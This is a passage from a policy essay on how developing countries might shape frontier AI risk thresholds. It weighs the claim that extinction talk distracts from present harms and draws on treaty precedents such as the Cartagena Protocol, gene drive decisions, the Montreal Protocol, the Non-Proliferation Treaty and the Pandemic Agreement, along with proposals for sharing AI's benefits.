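Singh and Vale apply the argument to poorer countries in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest post published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that researchers in rich countries mostly decide which problems receive the limited funding, and that dangers attract more interest when they are sudden, easy to picture and fall clearly within one academic field. An AI takeover meets these criteria, while toxic electronic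 waste and the loss of call-centre jobs do not, although the job losses may already threaten livelihoods in the Philippines. Singh and Vale cite a 2021 report that call centres were using chatbots almost 25 per cent of the time, up from under 10 per cent before the pandemic.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is strongest where attention is scarce. A ministry with three people working on AI can't send them to every meeting, and a summit text has room for only a few prominent subjects. But if catastrophe had been crowding out other concerns, removing it should have made room for firm promises about them. The New Delhi summit text left catastrophe out and still contained no such promises. Other obstacles, such as the cost of fixing present harms, seem to have prevented such commitments.

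Singh and Vale also want people to keep thinking about existential risk, but with a wider definition that counts how vulnerable a society is as well as how powerful the technology is. They borrow Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches an advanced stage of technology in a hopelessly bad way. In their view, a safe superintelligence that left poor countries in misery and ecological collapse should count. Negotiators who followed them would add to the harms that thresholds cover, but would have no reason to raise the threshold for weapons.

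Their most recent sources are from 2021, and their description of an AI apocalypse as "far-off" is now outdated. The Hugging Face hack of 2026 was both a present harm and a warning of worse harms.

### The claim that it serves AI companies

Some critics think that talk of extinction suits AI companies. An essay in the science magazine Undark asks why the people who build AI and profit from it are leading the calls to worry about existential risk. It suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms.

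This suspicion is fair, and it bears on who should be trusted to set the threshold, though a company's motives do not settle whether the danger is real. A company that writes its own threshold can choose one that barely restricts it, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow may protect them from competitors. People who hold this view should therefore want outsiders to write the thresholds and check the models, which would tighten oversight where companies have been slowest to give up control.

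The suspicion also explains less than it did in 2023. OpenAI presumably lost time and money by pausing Astra, although it still decided for itself when to end the pause.

### The claim that AI is already deadly for some people

A debate about whether AI might one day kill large numbers of people can seem absurd to people living under AI-assisted bombardment. Singh and Vale point out that rich countries and their allies develop autonomous weapons that militaries use in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa. They cite a UN panel's 2021 report on weapons in Libya that could find and attack retreating forces after launch. In *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, the digital rights group Access Now joins Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals in calling for an end to AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

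This claim points to a real gap in existing thresholds. California's list of catastrophic incidents leaves out military targeting, so if an officer approved a bad target on a model's advice, hundreds of people could die without the incident meeting the state's definition. Closing the gap would mean adding targeting to the list. Access Now wants to go further and make targeting a red line.

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, warn of both present harms and possible catastrophe in the same paragraph. They say that commercial AI in weapons is already enabling violations of international law and that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic.

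### Why some African and Asian voices reject the choice

African researchers who work on severe risk tend to treat present and future harms as one problem. Abungu and colleagues, for example, list mass death alongside lost jobs. If Ireri and colleagues are right about how much weak hospitals and power grids matter, some spending helps with both kinds of harm, since a clinic with reliable electricity can treat malaria now and would cope better with an engineered epidemic.

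Campaigners on present harms have made the same connection. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner well known for her work on disinformation, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Edetaen Ojo, who runs a Nigerian press freedom group, endorsed it for himself and the group, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*.

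Other civil society groups simply give priority to different matters. The Global Digital Justice Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Global South Alliance is a network of 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. In July 2026 they addressed a joint statement to the UN's Global Dialogue. It makes five main demands, which Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* lists:

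- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of poorer countries' minerals, land, water and cheap labour to build AI that mostly benefits others;
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate talks under which every state has duties but rich ones have more;
- an end to companies' impunity for harm in their supply chains;
- fairer international rules on data;
- investment in publicly owned computing power.

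None of these demands concerns extinction or describes it as a distraction. The Global South Alliance was among the groups that requested red lines in Geneva, so the omission of catastrophe from one statement is weak evidence of indifference to it. Differentiated responsibilities could help with thresholds, since a treaty based on that principle could put strict limits on frontier companies while placing few duties on Malawi.

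### Whether headlines about extinction reduce concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

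Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about existential threats should have rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses lower than the control group did.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
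|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
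| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some would look true by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harm. The only result that supports the distraction claim is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which was not quite statistically significant. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of a random one. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

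This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and agendas, since a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both deepfakes and extinction. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

The results may not carry over to developing countries either. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most had probably read about AI many times. Someone in rural Pakistan who has barely heard of AI could form their whole idea of it from five frightening headlines. The immediate harms might also differ. A headline about extinction may weaken a distant donor's concern about electronic waste in Ghana more than it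 weakens an American's concern about biased software.

Americans and Britons may be the right people to study on that last point, because Singh and Vale complain mainly about how people in rich countries set the agenda. To test that, researchers could show the same headlines to donors or officials in Washington and London, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between severe risks and harms in poorer countries.

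### Critics of present harms who want a moratorium

The distraction claim could loosen thresholds if governments cited it as a reason to drop them. Michael Kratsios came close to doing so in New Delhi, but he rejected global governance, while most of the critics above want binding rules for companies.

On September 29, 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts called for an immediate global halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, as Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports. The call went further than any government had, and its signatories work largely on present harms, in fields such as labour rights, racial justice and the environment. In the full text, included in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they note that experts warn of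 an existential threat, and in the next sentence they list fraud, surveillance, weapons and lost entry-level jobs as harms that AI is already causing or accelerating.

The halt would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and confirm that developers can contain them and shut them down.
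- Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies prevent human rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability if they don't.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain.
- Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

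This threshold is much stricter than frontier companies' policies in the harms it covers, what it triggers and who checks. But its level is vague, because the signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm" without saying how much potential is too much. They also treat the companies' warnings as a reason to stop the companies, which turns suspicion about the companies' motives into an argument for control.

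The moratorium would also restrict access, contrary to what most developing countries' governments have asked for. Unlike a pause on training, a ban on deployment and sale could take existing models away from a clinic in Rwanda or a bank in India. Governments that wanted to pause training but keep existing models would have to separate the pause from the ban, and the statement's signatories might object that models already on sale are causing the harms they document.

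Governments may not bring these demands to a negotiation. Media Rights Agenda, which joined the call, is based in Nigeria, whose vice president had rejected "paranoia" about AI at the UN that same month. If broader participation means more seats for governments, the campaigners will affect thresholds only as far as they can persuade their own ministers. If civil society also had a say, there would probably be more demands to stop frontier development and to cover harms that no current threshold includes.

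## Developing countries in biosafety and synthetic biology talks

A government's position means more when a binding treaty is at stake than when it gives a speech or signs an open call. Most developing countries helped negotiate the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, a binding treaty that governments adopted in Montreal on January 29, 2000. It covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, which were a new technology that foreign companies had developed and would profit from. Most developing countries wanted stricter rules than the exporters did, as the exposure argument would predict, and they got some of them.

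### Five groups of countries

The main exporters of modified crops formed the Miami Group at a meeting in Miami in the summer of 1998, according to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), a law journal article. Its members were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which Ethiopia led. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008) lists three other groups: the European Union, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe, and a Compromise Group that included Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland.

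The Like-Minded Group wanted exporters to get an importing country's consent before shipping anything. In *United States*, a chapter on the American position, Enright explains that most developing countries had no experience with modern biotechnology and felt unable to review it properly. They feared that without a protocol, nothing would protect them from irresponsible companies. A government that can't test a frontier AI model has much the same reason to want international rules.

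Negotiators first tried to finish the treaty in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. They failed mainly over commodities, meaning bulk grain for food, animal feed or processing, which the draft left out. Third World Network, a campaigning research group that sided with the developing countries, reports that the Like-Minded Group rejected this omission because it wanted a protocol in order to make exporters ask permission first. The EU offered to include commodities but to deal with them only after the treaty took effect. The Miami Group rejected that offer and insisted that trade agreements take priority over the new treaty. Multinational Monitor (1999) counted about 125 countries in favour of a strong protocol, which six countries had blocked.

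Up to this point, the talks had followed the law of the least ambitious programme. But eleven months later, the same governments agreed on a text stricter than the Miami Group had wanted.

### What importing countries gained and gave up

Under the Protocol's main procedure, advance informed agreement, an exporter must notify the importing government in writing before the first shipment of a modified seed and describe the organism and its risks. The government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, prohibit it, or ask for more information or time. It can also make the exporter pay for the risk assessment, which matters to a country with few laboratories.

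Commodities got a much weaker procedure. This was the developing countries' largest concession, since grain made up the great bulk of the trade.

| | Seeds and other organisms for release | Grain for food, feed or processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The exporter notifies the importing government | A country that approves a crop for its own market posts the decision in a shared database within 15 days |
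| How the importer decides | Under the Protocol's procedure, within 270 days | Under its own law; a developing country without one can announce that it will assess the risk within 270 days |
| If the importer does not reply | Silence is not consent | Silence is neither consent nor refusal |
| If the science is uncertain | The importer may still refuse (Article 10) | The importer may still refuse (Article 11) |
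| Shipping documents | State that the cargo is modified | State that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms |

The precaution clauses in Articles 10 and 11 use almost the same words. Under both, a lack of scientific certainty about an organism's possible harm "shall not prevent" a country from making an import decision to avoid or reduce that harm. An importing country therefore doesn't have to prove that a seed is dangerous before keeping it out.

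World Trade Organization rules also let a government restrict a product when the evidence is insufficient, but only provisionally, and the government must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Under the Protocol, an exporter can ask for a review when new evidence appears, but there is no general deadline for ending a precautionary restriction. The negotiators never settled which rules take precedence. The preamble states that the Protocol doesn't change countries' rights under existing agreements, but also that the Protocol isn't subordinate to those agreements.

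The precaution clauses are the most useful part for someone designing an AI threshold. Under a rule like Article 10, a regulator could withhold approval without evidence of a dangerous capability, because nobody yet knew what the model could do.

### Why the exporters compromised

The exporters could block the treaty, but without it every importing government would still have been free to ban modified seed on its own terms. The EU had in effect stopped approving new modified crops in 1998. A treaty with deadlines and risk assessments at least gave exporters a predictable procedure.

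The text became stricter even though the talks worked by consensus, partly because having no agreement was often worse for the exporters than for the importers.

It is harder to say how much of the result the developing countries achieved themselves. They were the larger group, but the EU had the rich market and usually supported them on the disputed points. Without European help, the Like-Minded Group might have got much less.

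The United States never joined the Protocol, which is open only to members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty it has not ratified. Of the six Miami Group countries, only Uruguay later became a party, although the Protocol has more than 170 parties. The Protocol still has influence beyond its members, because American seed companies must obey an importing country's biosafety law to sell there.

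Staying out of the Protocol still had advantages. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU over its delays in approving genetically modified crops. The EU wanted the panel to take the Protocol into account, but the panel declined because the three complainants were not parties to it. In 2006 the panel ruled that the EU had delayed unduly.

### Developing countries with crops to sell

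Half of the Miami Group were developing countries at the time. Argentina had the clearest reason to join. In 1999 it grew about 17 per cent of the world's modified crops, and Argentina, the United States and Canada together grew almost all of them. Chile produced modified seed for export. These governments had as little biosafety expertise as some members of the Like-Minded Group, but they could lose exports under a rule that let importers refuse modified crops.

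Brazil sided with other developing countries in the Cartagena talks, but its interests changed when its farmers took up modified soybeans on a large scale. At a meeting of the Protocol's parties in 2005, most countries wanted grain documents to state that a cargo "contains" modified organisms, instead of "may contain", but Brazil and New Zealand blocked the change. A year later, as host of the next meeting, Brazil helped broker a compromise that requires "contains" only when the exporter knows what is in the cargo.

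India could similarly help write strict AI rules into a treaty now, then oppose tighter ones once Indian companies reach the frontier.

### Gene drives and malaria

A gene drive is a genetic change that scientists build to spread through a wild population. Normally a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself in the parent's reproductive cells, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A gene drive that makes female mosquitoes infertile, for example, could greatly reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria.

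Suppose one mosquito in a hundred carries a gene drive, mosquitoes mate at random, and carriers pass the drive to all their offspring. A mosquito then lacks the drive only if both of its parents did. The share without it falls from 99 per cent to 92 per cent in three generations and to under 1 per cent in nine. Real drives would spread less smoothly, partly because mosquitoes can evolve resistance, but a small release could still change mosquitoes in several countries.

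The countries that had pressed for precaution on maize split over gene drives in November 2018, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Egypt. Bolivia and others sought a moratorium, and a draft text would have asked governments to "refrain from" releasing gene drive organisms, even in experiments. African governments resisted it. Malaria was then killing more than 400,000 people a year, over nine in ten of them in Africa, and an African Union expert panel had recommended investing in gene drives as a possible remedy.

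The outcome, decision 14/19, calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to "only consider" releasing these organisms if three conditions are met. Scientists must have assessed the risks of the particular case. Measures to limit harm must be in place, as appropriate. Where appropriate, the people responsible must have sought or obtained the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who could be affected.

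In AI terms, the moratorium would have been a red line, and the decision replaced it with a threshold that can be crossed by meeting conditions. The conditions are substantive, but "as appropriate" leaves each government plenty of room to interpret them. African countries made the text looser than Bolivia wanted, and they did so on behalf of the people most exposed to the disease and quite possibly to the side effects.

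African governments haven't always welcomed such research since then. Grist reports that in August 2025 a non-profit released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso as part of work against malaria, and the authorities shut the project down a week later. The mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. Burkina Faso's earlier support for biotechnology had depended on results. It was one of the keenest adopters of modified cotton in Africa, but gave it up in 2016 after the fibres proved too short to fetch a good price.

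### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous organisations, voted on the same question in October 2025. Motion 133, *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, argued that nobody could recall a gene drive after its release and that existing liability rules were inadequate. A French group proposed it, and four of the seven co-sponsors came from developing countries: two groups from Benin, one from Pakistan and one from Ecuador that represents Indigenous peoples of the Amazon.

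Members rejected the moratorium. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) calls the result narrow, and IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the motion as not approved. The often repeated margin of one vote deserves some caution because it comes from *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) by GMWatch, a campaign group that supported the ban. The day before, members had approved by a wide margin a policy on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, that favours judging each use separately. *Innovation Wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, an American group that backed the policy, reports 88 per cent in favour.

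The split was not between rich and poor countries, and African organisations were on both sides. Ghanaian Times' *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course* (2025) quotes Yacine Djibo, the founder of the health campaign Speak Up Africa, who welcomed the result because it kept "all potential options on the table" against malaria. In the GMWatch article, the director of Sungi Development Foundation, the Pakistani co-sponsor, said that a few well-resourced technology developers had shaped IUCN's agenda. Germany was also cautious and tried to postpone the vote on the policy until members had seen the text of the moratorium, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 October 2025* (2025).

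IUCN had been stricter two decades earlier. In 2004 its state members voted 84 to 48 for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms, according to GMWatch's *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004). IUCN votes are not binding, and these two don't prove that the same governments changed their minds, because the later motion concerned only wild species.

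Talks under the Convention on Biological Diversity have moved towards access to technology. At the 2024 conference in Colombia, governments welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the technology. Work then turned to a plan to help countries acquire skills and technology in synthetic biology. The Convention's scientific advisers met in Nairobi and sent the 2026 conference a draft, reproduced in the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026). Governments had still not agreed whether to "adopt" the plan or "take note" of it, or whether to call it voluntary. Third World Network complained that the meeting had left the major differences unresolved. O'Loughlin, writing in *CBD SBSTTA-28* for Target Malaria, a research project that develops gene drives, saw both opportunities and challenges in the debates.

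At the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, governments adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a detailed account of the main outcomes, has no separate section on synthetic biology. It would surely have had one if governments had adopted a worldwide moratorium on gene drives, so the 2018 conditions are most likely still the standard.

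### What precaution cost Zambia and Kenya

Zambia refused genetically modified maize in 2002, before the Protocol took effect. Drought had left almost three million Zambians in need of food aid, and much of what the UN's World Food Programme could offer came from the United States, where farmers grew modified and ordinary maize together. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize "poison". His government also feared that farmers would plant some of it and that its pollen would spread to local varieties, which could put off European buyers of Zambian farm products. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted the maize on the condition that it was milled first so it couldn't be planted, but Zambia refused even milled maize.

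The World Food Programme had to remove grain already in the country and find other supplies. In at least one town, hungry people broke into a store to take the maize. The mass starvation many had predicted did not happen, partly because replacement food arrived and the next harvest was about twice as large. Nobody has established how many people, if any, died because of the refusal.

Zambia did keep modified maize out of its fields. Refusing it probably had no health benefit, since Americans had eaten the same maize for years without any established harm. President Mwanawasa could reply that Zambians eat maize at almost every meal and that his government couldn't check its safety itself. That is a fair argument for precaution in general, but a weak one for refusing milled grain during a food crisis.

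Kenya, the first country to sign the Protocol, banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012. Its cabinet acted after a French study reported tumours in rats that had eaten modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later because the results were inconclusive, but the ban stayed for almost another nine years. The ban made shortages harder to deal with, because South Africa, the region's largest maize exporter, grows mostly modified varieties.

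During those years Kenya approved a modified cotton for its farmers. The cabinet lifted the food ban in October 2022, during the worst drought in 40 years. Opponents went to court, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the new policy while it considered their case.

The delay in lifting the ban shows that a precautionary limit can outlast the evidence for it. This happens because officials risk less blame for keeping a limit than for removing it. An AI treaty that let a country refuse a model because of uncertainty would therefore also need a deadline for reviewing the evidence.

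President William Ruto, whose government lifted the ban, later signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The two decisions are easy to reconcile because modified maize offered Kenya food during a drought, whereas mandatory AI testing would mainly burden American and Chinese companies.

Developing countries cared more about who expected to gain from a technology than about where it came from. Much of the money and science behind gene drives comes from Europe and America, but African governments defended the research because they expected Africans to benefit. They were strictest about products whose profits went abroad and that had no benefits they could see at home. If AI follows this pattern, a developing country's support for a strict threshold should weaken as its hospitals, farms and companies come to rely on frontier models.

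### No border stops a model trained abroad

Cartagena is good evidence that developing countries will press for precaution, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed with frontier AI. The Protocol depends on a country's power to stop shipments of products such as seed at its border, and that power offers much less protection against AI. If someone uses an American model to design a pathogen, or an AI agent attacks a bank from a server in another country, the harm can reach Zambia even if Zambia never allowed the model to be sold there.

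In the earlier numerical model, the frontier state's preferred limit gave the non-frontier state 16 units of benefit and 64 units of harm, a net loss of 48. If AI were like maize, the non-frontier state could refuse it, avoid both, and return to zero. If the harm comes anyway, a state that refuses the product loses only the benefit and ends up 64 units worse off instead of 48. A government in that position should take the product and look for another way to restrain its maker.

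The states' bargaining positions are also reversed. Importers could keep closing their markets when the biosafety talks broke down, but a breakdown in AI talks leaves frontier companies free to keep training models.

Import control would still help with some AI risks. A government could require a foreign company to provide test results before selling a system to banks or schools, and treat silence as refusal. Countries with small markets could do this together to make compliance worthwhile for the company. The rule would protect people from defects in products they use, such as a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Swahili.

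The Protocol does cover modified organisms that cross a border unintentionally. Under Article 17, a government that learns of such a release must notify the countries it could affect and consult them about how to respond. A separate agreement on liability took effect in 2018. These duties resemble the incident reports and compensation that leaders called for in 2026, but they apply once a release has happened, and the affected country has no right to prevent it.

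Gene drives are a closer parallel to frontier AI than maize is, because they can cross borders and nobody can recall them. That makes the 2018 decision the most worrying precedent for people who expect developing countries to tighten thresholds. African governments accepted this kind of risk because they hoped it would save African lives. However, they had reason to expect most of the benefit, and non-frontier states have no such reason with AI. The African governments also agreed to conditions on any release.

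An equivalent of advance informed agreement for catastrophic AI would require a company in California to obtain Malawi's consent before training a dangerous model. The Miami Group resisted giving importing countries a say over grain shipped to their own ports, and the final Protocol gave those countries no say over what American companies developed or American farmers planted in the United States.

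## Trading benefits for support of risk limits

Malawi can't veto a training run in California, but it might support risk limits in exchange for something it wants. In the usual proposal, frontier states offer money, computing power or access to AI, and other states support or accept limits on AI's risks. These offers, known as benefit-sharing, can tighten thresholds, but they can also lead governments to accept looser thresholds than they would otherwise have demanded.

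### When such a bargain works

A bargain must meet four conditions to tighten a threshold. The recipient must value the benefit more than the freedom it gives up. The providers must be able to withhold the benefit from states that stay out or cheat, and they must deliver it to the rest. The benefit must not itself spread the danger.

A state gains from joining if (d − s)·B is greater than F, where B is the value of the benefit, F is the value of the freedom the state gives up, d is the chance that the benefit arrives, and s is the share of it that outsiders get anyway. With B = 10, F = 5, d = 0.9 and s = 0.1, joining is worth 8 and the state gives up freedom worth 5. If the chance of delivery falls to 0.5, joining is worth only 4 and the state should refuse. It should also refuse if delivery stays likely but outsiders get half of the benefit anyway.

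The formula leaves out the danger to everyone else. A government might welcome a gift of model weights even if it makes the world less safe.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries agreed to halve their use. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before starting. China and India still stayed out. They used small amounts of CFCs but planned to make many more refrigerators, and the grace period only postponed the cost of switching to substitutes.

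In 1990 governments added a fund to pay that cost. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more once China, India and others joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had ended almost all their use of CFCs by 2010, and donors have contributed more than $4 billion to the fund.

From 1990, the Protocol's members also banned imports of CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, so a country that stayed out lost export markets as well as aid. Recipients had some protection against broken promises. They held half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and a developing country could formally report that it was unable to comply because the money or technology had not arrived.

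The technology the fund shared was mostly safe, since a factory that makes a substitute doesn't make more CFCs. Some substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. Scientists also detected cheating through air samples. They traced part of a rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the discovery became public. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so an AI bargain would need inspectors or some way to monitor chips.

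This is the most encouraging precedent, but the fund was not the only reason it succeeded. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the trade ban would have hurt countries that stayed out even without the fund. The paying countries had also accepted strict limits on themselves before they asked anyone else to join, which the United States has not done for AI.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

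Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, every member gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, except the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. In return, members promised the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate disarmament.

About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy feared there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's promotion of peaceful nuclear energy as a way to draw states in. But many states also had an ally's nuclear protection or no use for a bomb, so the promise of technology probably explains only part of their restraint.

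The benefits delivered have been modest. The IAEA helps about 150 countries, mainly in areas such as cancer treatment, crops and water. In the early 2020s it asked members for roughly €90 million a year for this work, or about €600,000 for each country it helps. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, although the cost of reactors explains that better than broken promises do.

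Sharing nuclear technology sometimes helped spread the ability to build weapons. In 1974 India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then tightened their rules, and developing countries that had joined the treaty complained that they were losing technology they had been promised. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from their main restriction. A state that had refused the bargain thus got much of its benefit, which gives other states less reason to join one.

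The deeper complaint is about inequality. The disarmament promise has no deadline, and in 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let it lapse. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

An AI treaty on this model would tighten limits on who may obtain powerful AI while leaving the United States and China largely free to build it. Developing countries would have reason to give nothing up until the frontier states committed to specific dates and numbers for their own restraint.

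### The Pandemic Agreement

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 framework under which vaccine makers sign contracts to supply WHO with roughly a tenth of their production in a flu pandemic.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on May 20, 2025, would apply the same idea to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

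Governments have not finished the annex that will contain the details. They missed their May 2026 target and now aim to have it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. So at the end of 2026, it does not require any country to share pathogens or any company to supply vaccines.

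Trust is a large part of the problem. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that developing countries wanted binding contracts with drug companies at the September round of talks. The EU negotiator Americo Zampetti warned that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens could derail the whole agreement, according to Cullinan's other September report. The mood may have been better than that suggests. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates saw their positions converging and no reason to rush, though they had still not settled what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential.

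Because the two kinds of sharing are tied together, the agreement's other provisions, including those on preventing outbreaks, are delayed too. An AI threshold tied to a benefits annex could be delayed just as long, while companies released several generations of models.

The link may also give countries little leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) points out that a company refused a pathogen by one country can often get it elsewhere. Love would enforce benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy the products, because they have more power over manufacturers then. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a frontier company needs almost nothing that only Malawi can supply, but it does need permission to sell.

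### Proposals for AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that frontier states could share: resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished models; and money. Frontier states could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. A country that expects a share of the gains also has less reason to start a risky programme of its own. But if shared technology brings a country close to the frontier, it may be tempted to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

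Newer proposals mostly combine these options. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data, along with funds set up through the UN and development banks. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, want multilateral finance and contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier. They argue that the ability to evaluate models and obtain computing power matters more than "seats at the table". But a country without a seat would have no say in where a threshold was set, even if it could check models against it.

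The form of payment affects which limit recipients prefer. In the earlier model, the non-frontier state gains 2 from each unit of AI capability, has a vulnerability of 2 and prefers a limit of 1. A fixed grant would not change that preference, but a dividend worth 1 for each unit of capability would raise the state's gain to 3 and its preferred limit to 1.5, because it would profit when frontier companies develop more capable AI. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would be useful insurance because its payments would rise as AI disrupted more jobs, but it would also give poor countries a stake in looser limits.

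#### The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building

The best-known funding proposal comes from United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres. His July 2025 report set out voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure so that every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres gave a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026).

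That is less than 50 cents for each person in a developing country, and about one per cent of the $285.9 billion that, according to Cai and Guan, private investors put into American AI in 2025.

No government or company seems to have publicly pledged money for the proposed Global AI Fund. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still preparing his recommendations, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In November, the fund was still a proposal.

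Countries would also receive money from the fund without having to give anything in return, so it is aid and not yet a bargain. Donors could require safety duties in exchange, but the countries that most need the money are the least able to carry them out. Paying for the staff and equipment first and setting the duties later would make more sense.

#### Shared computing power

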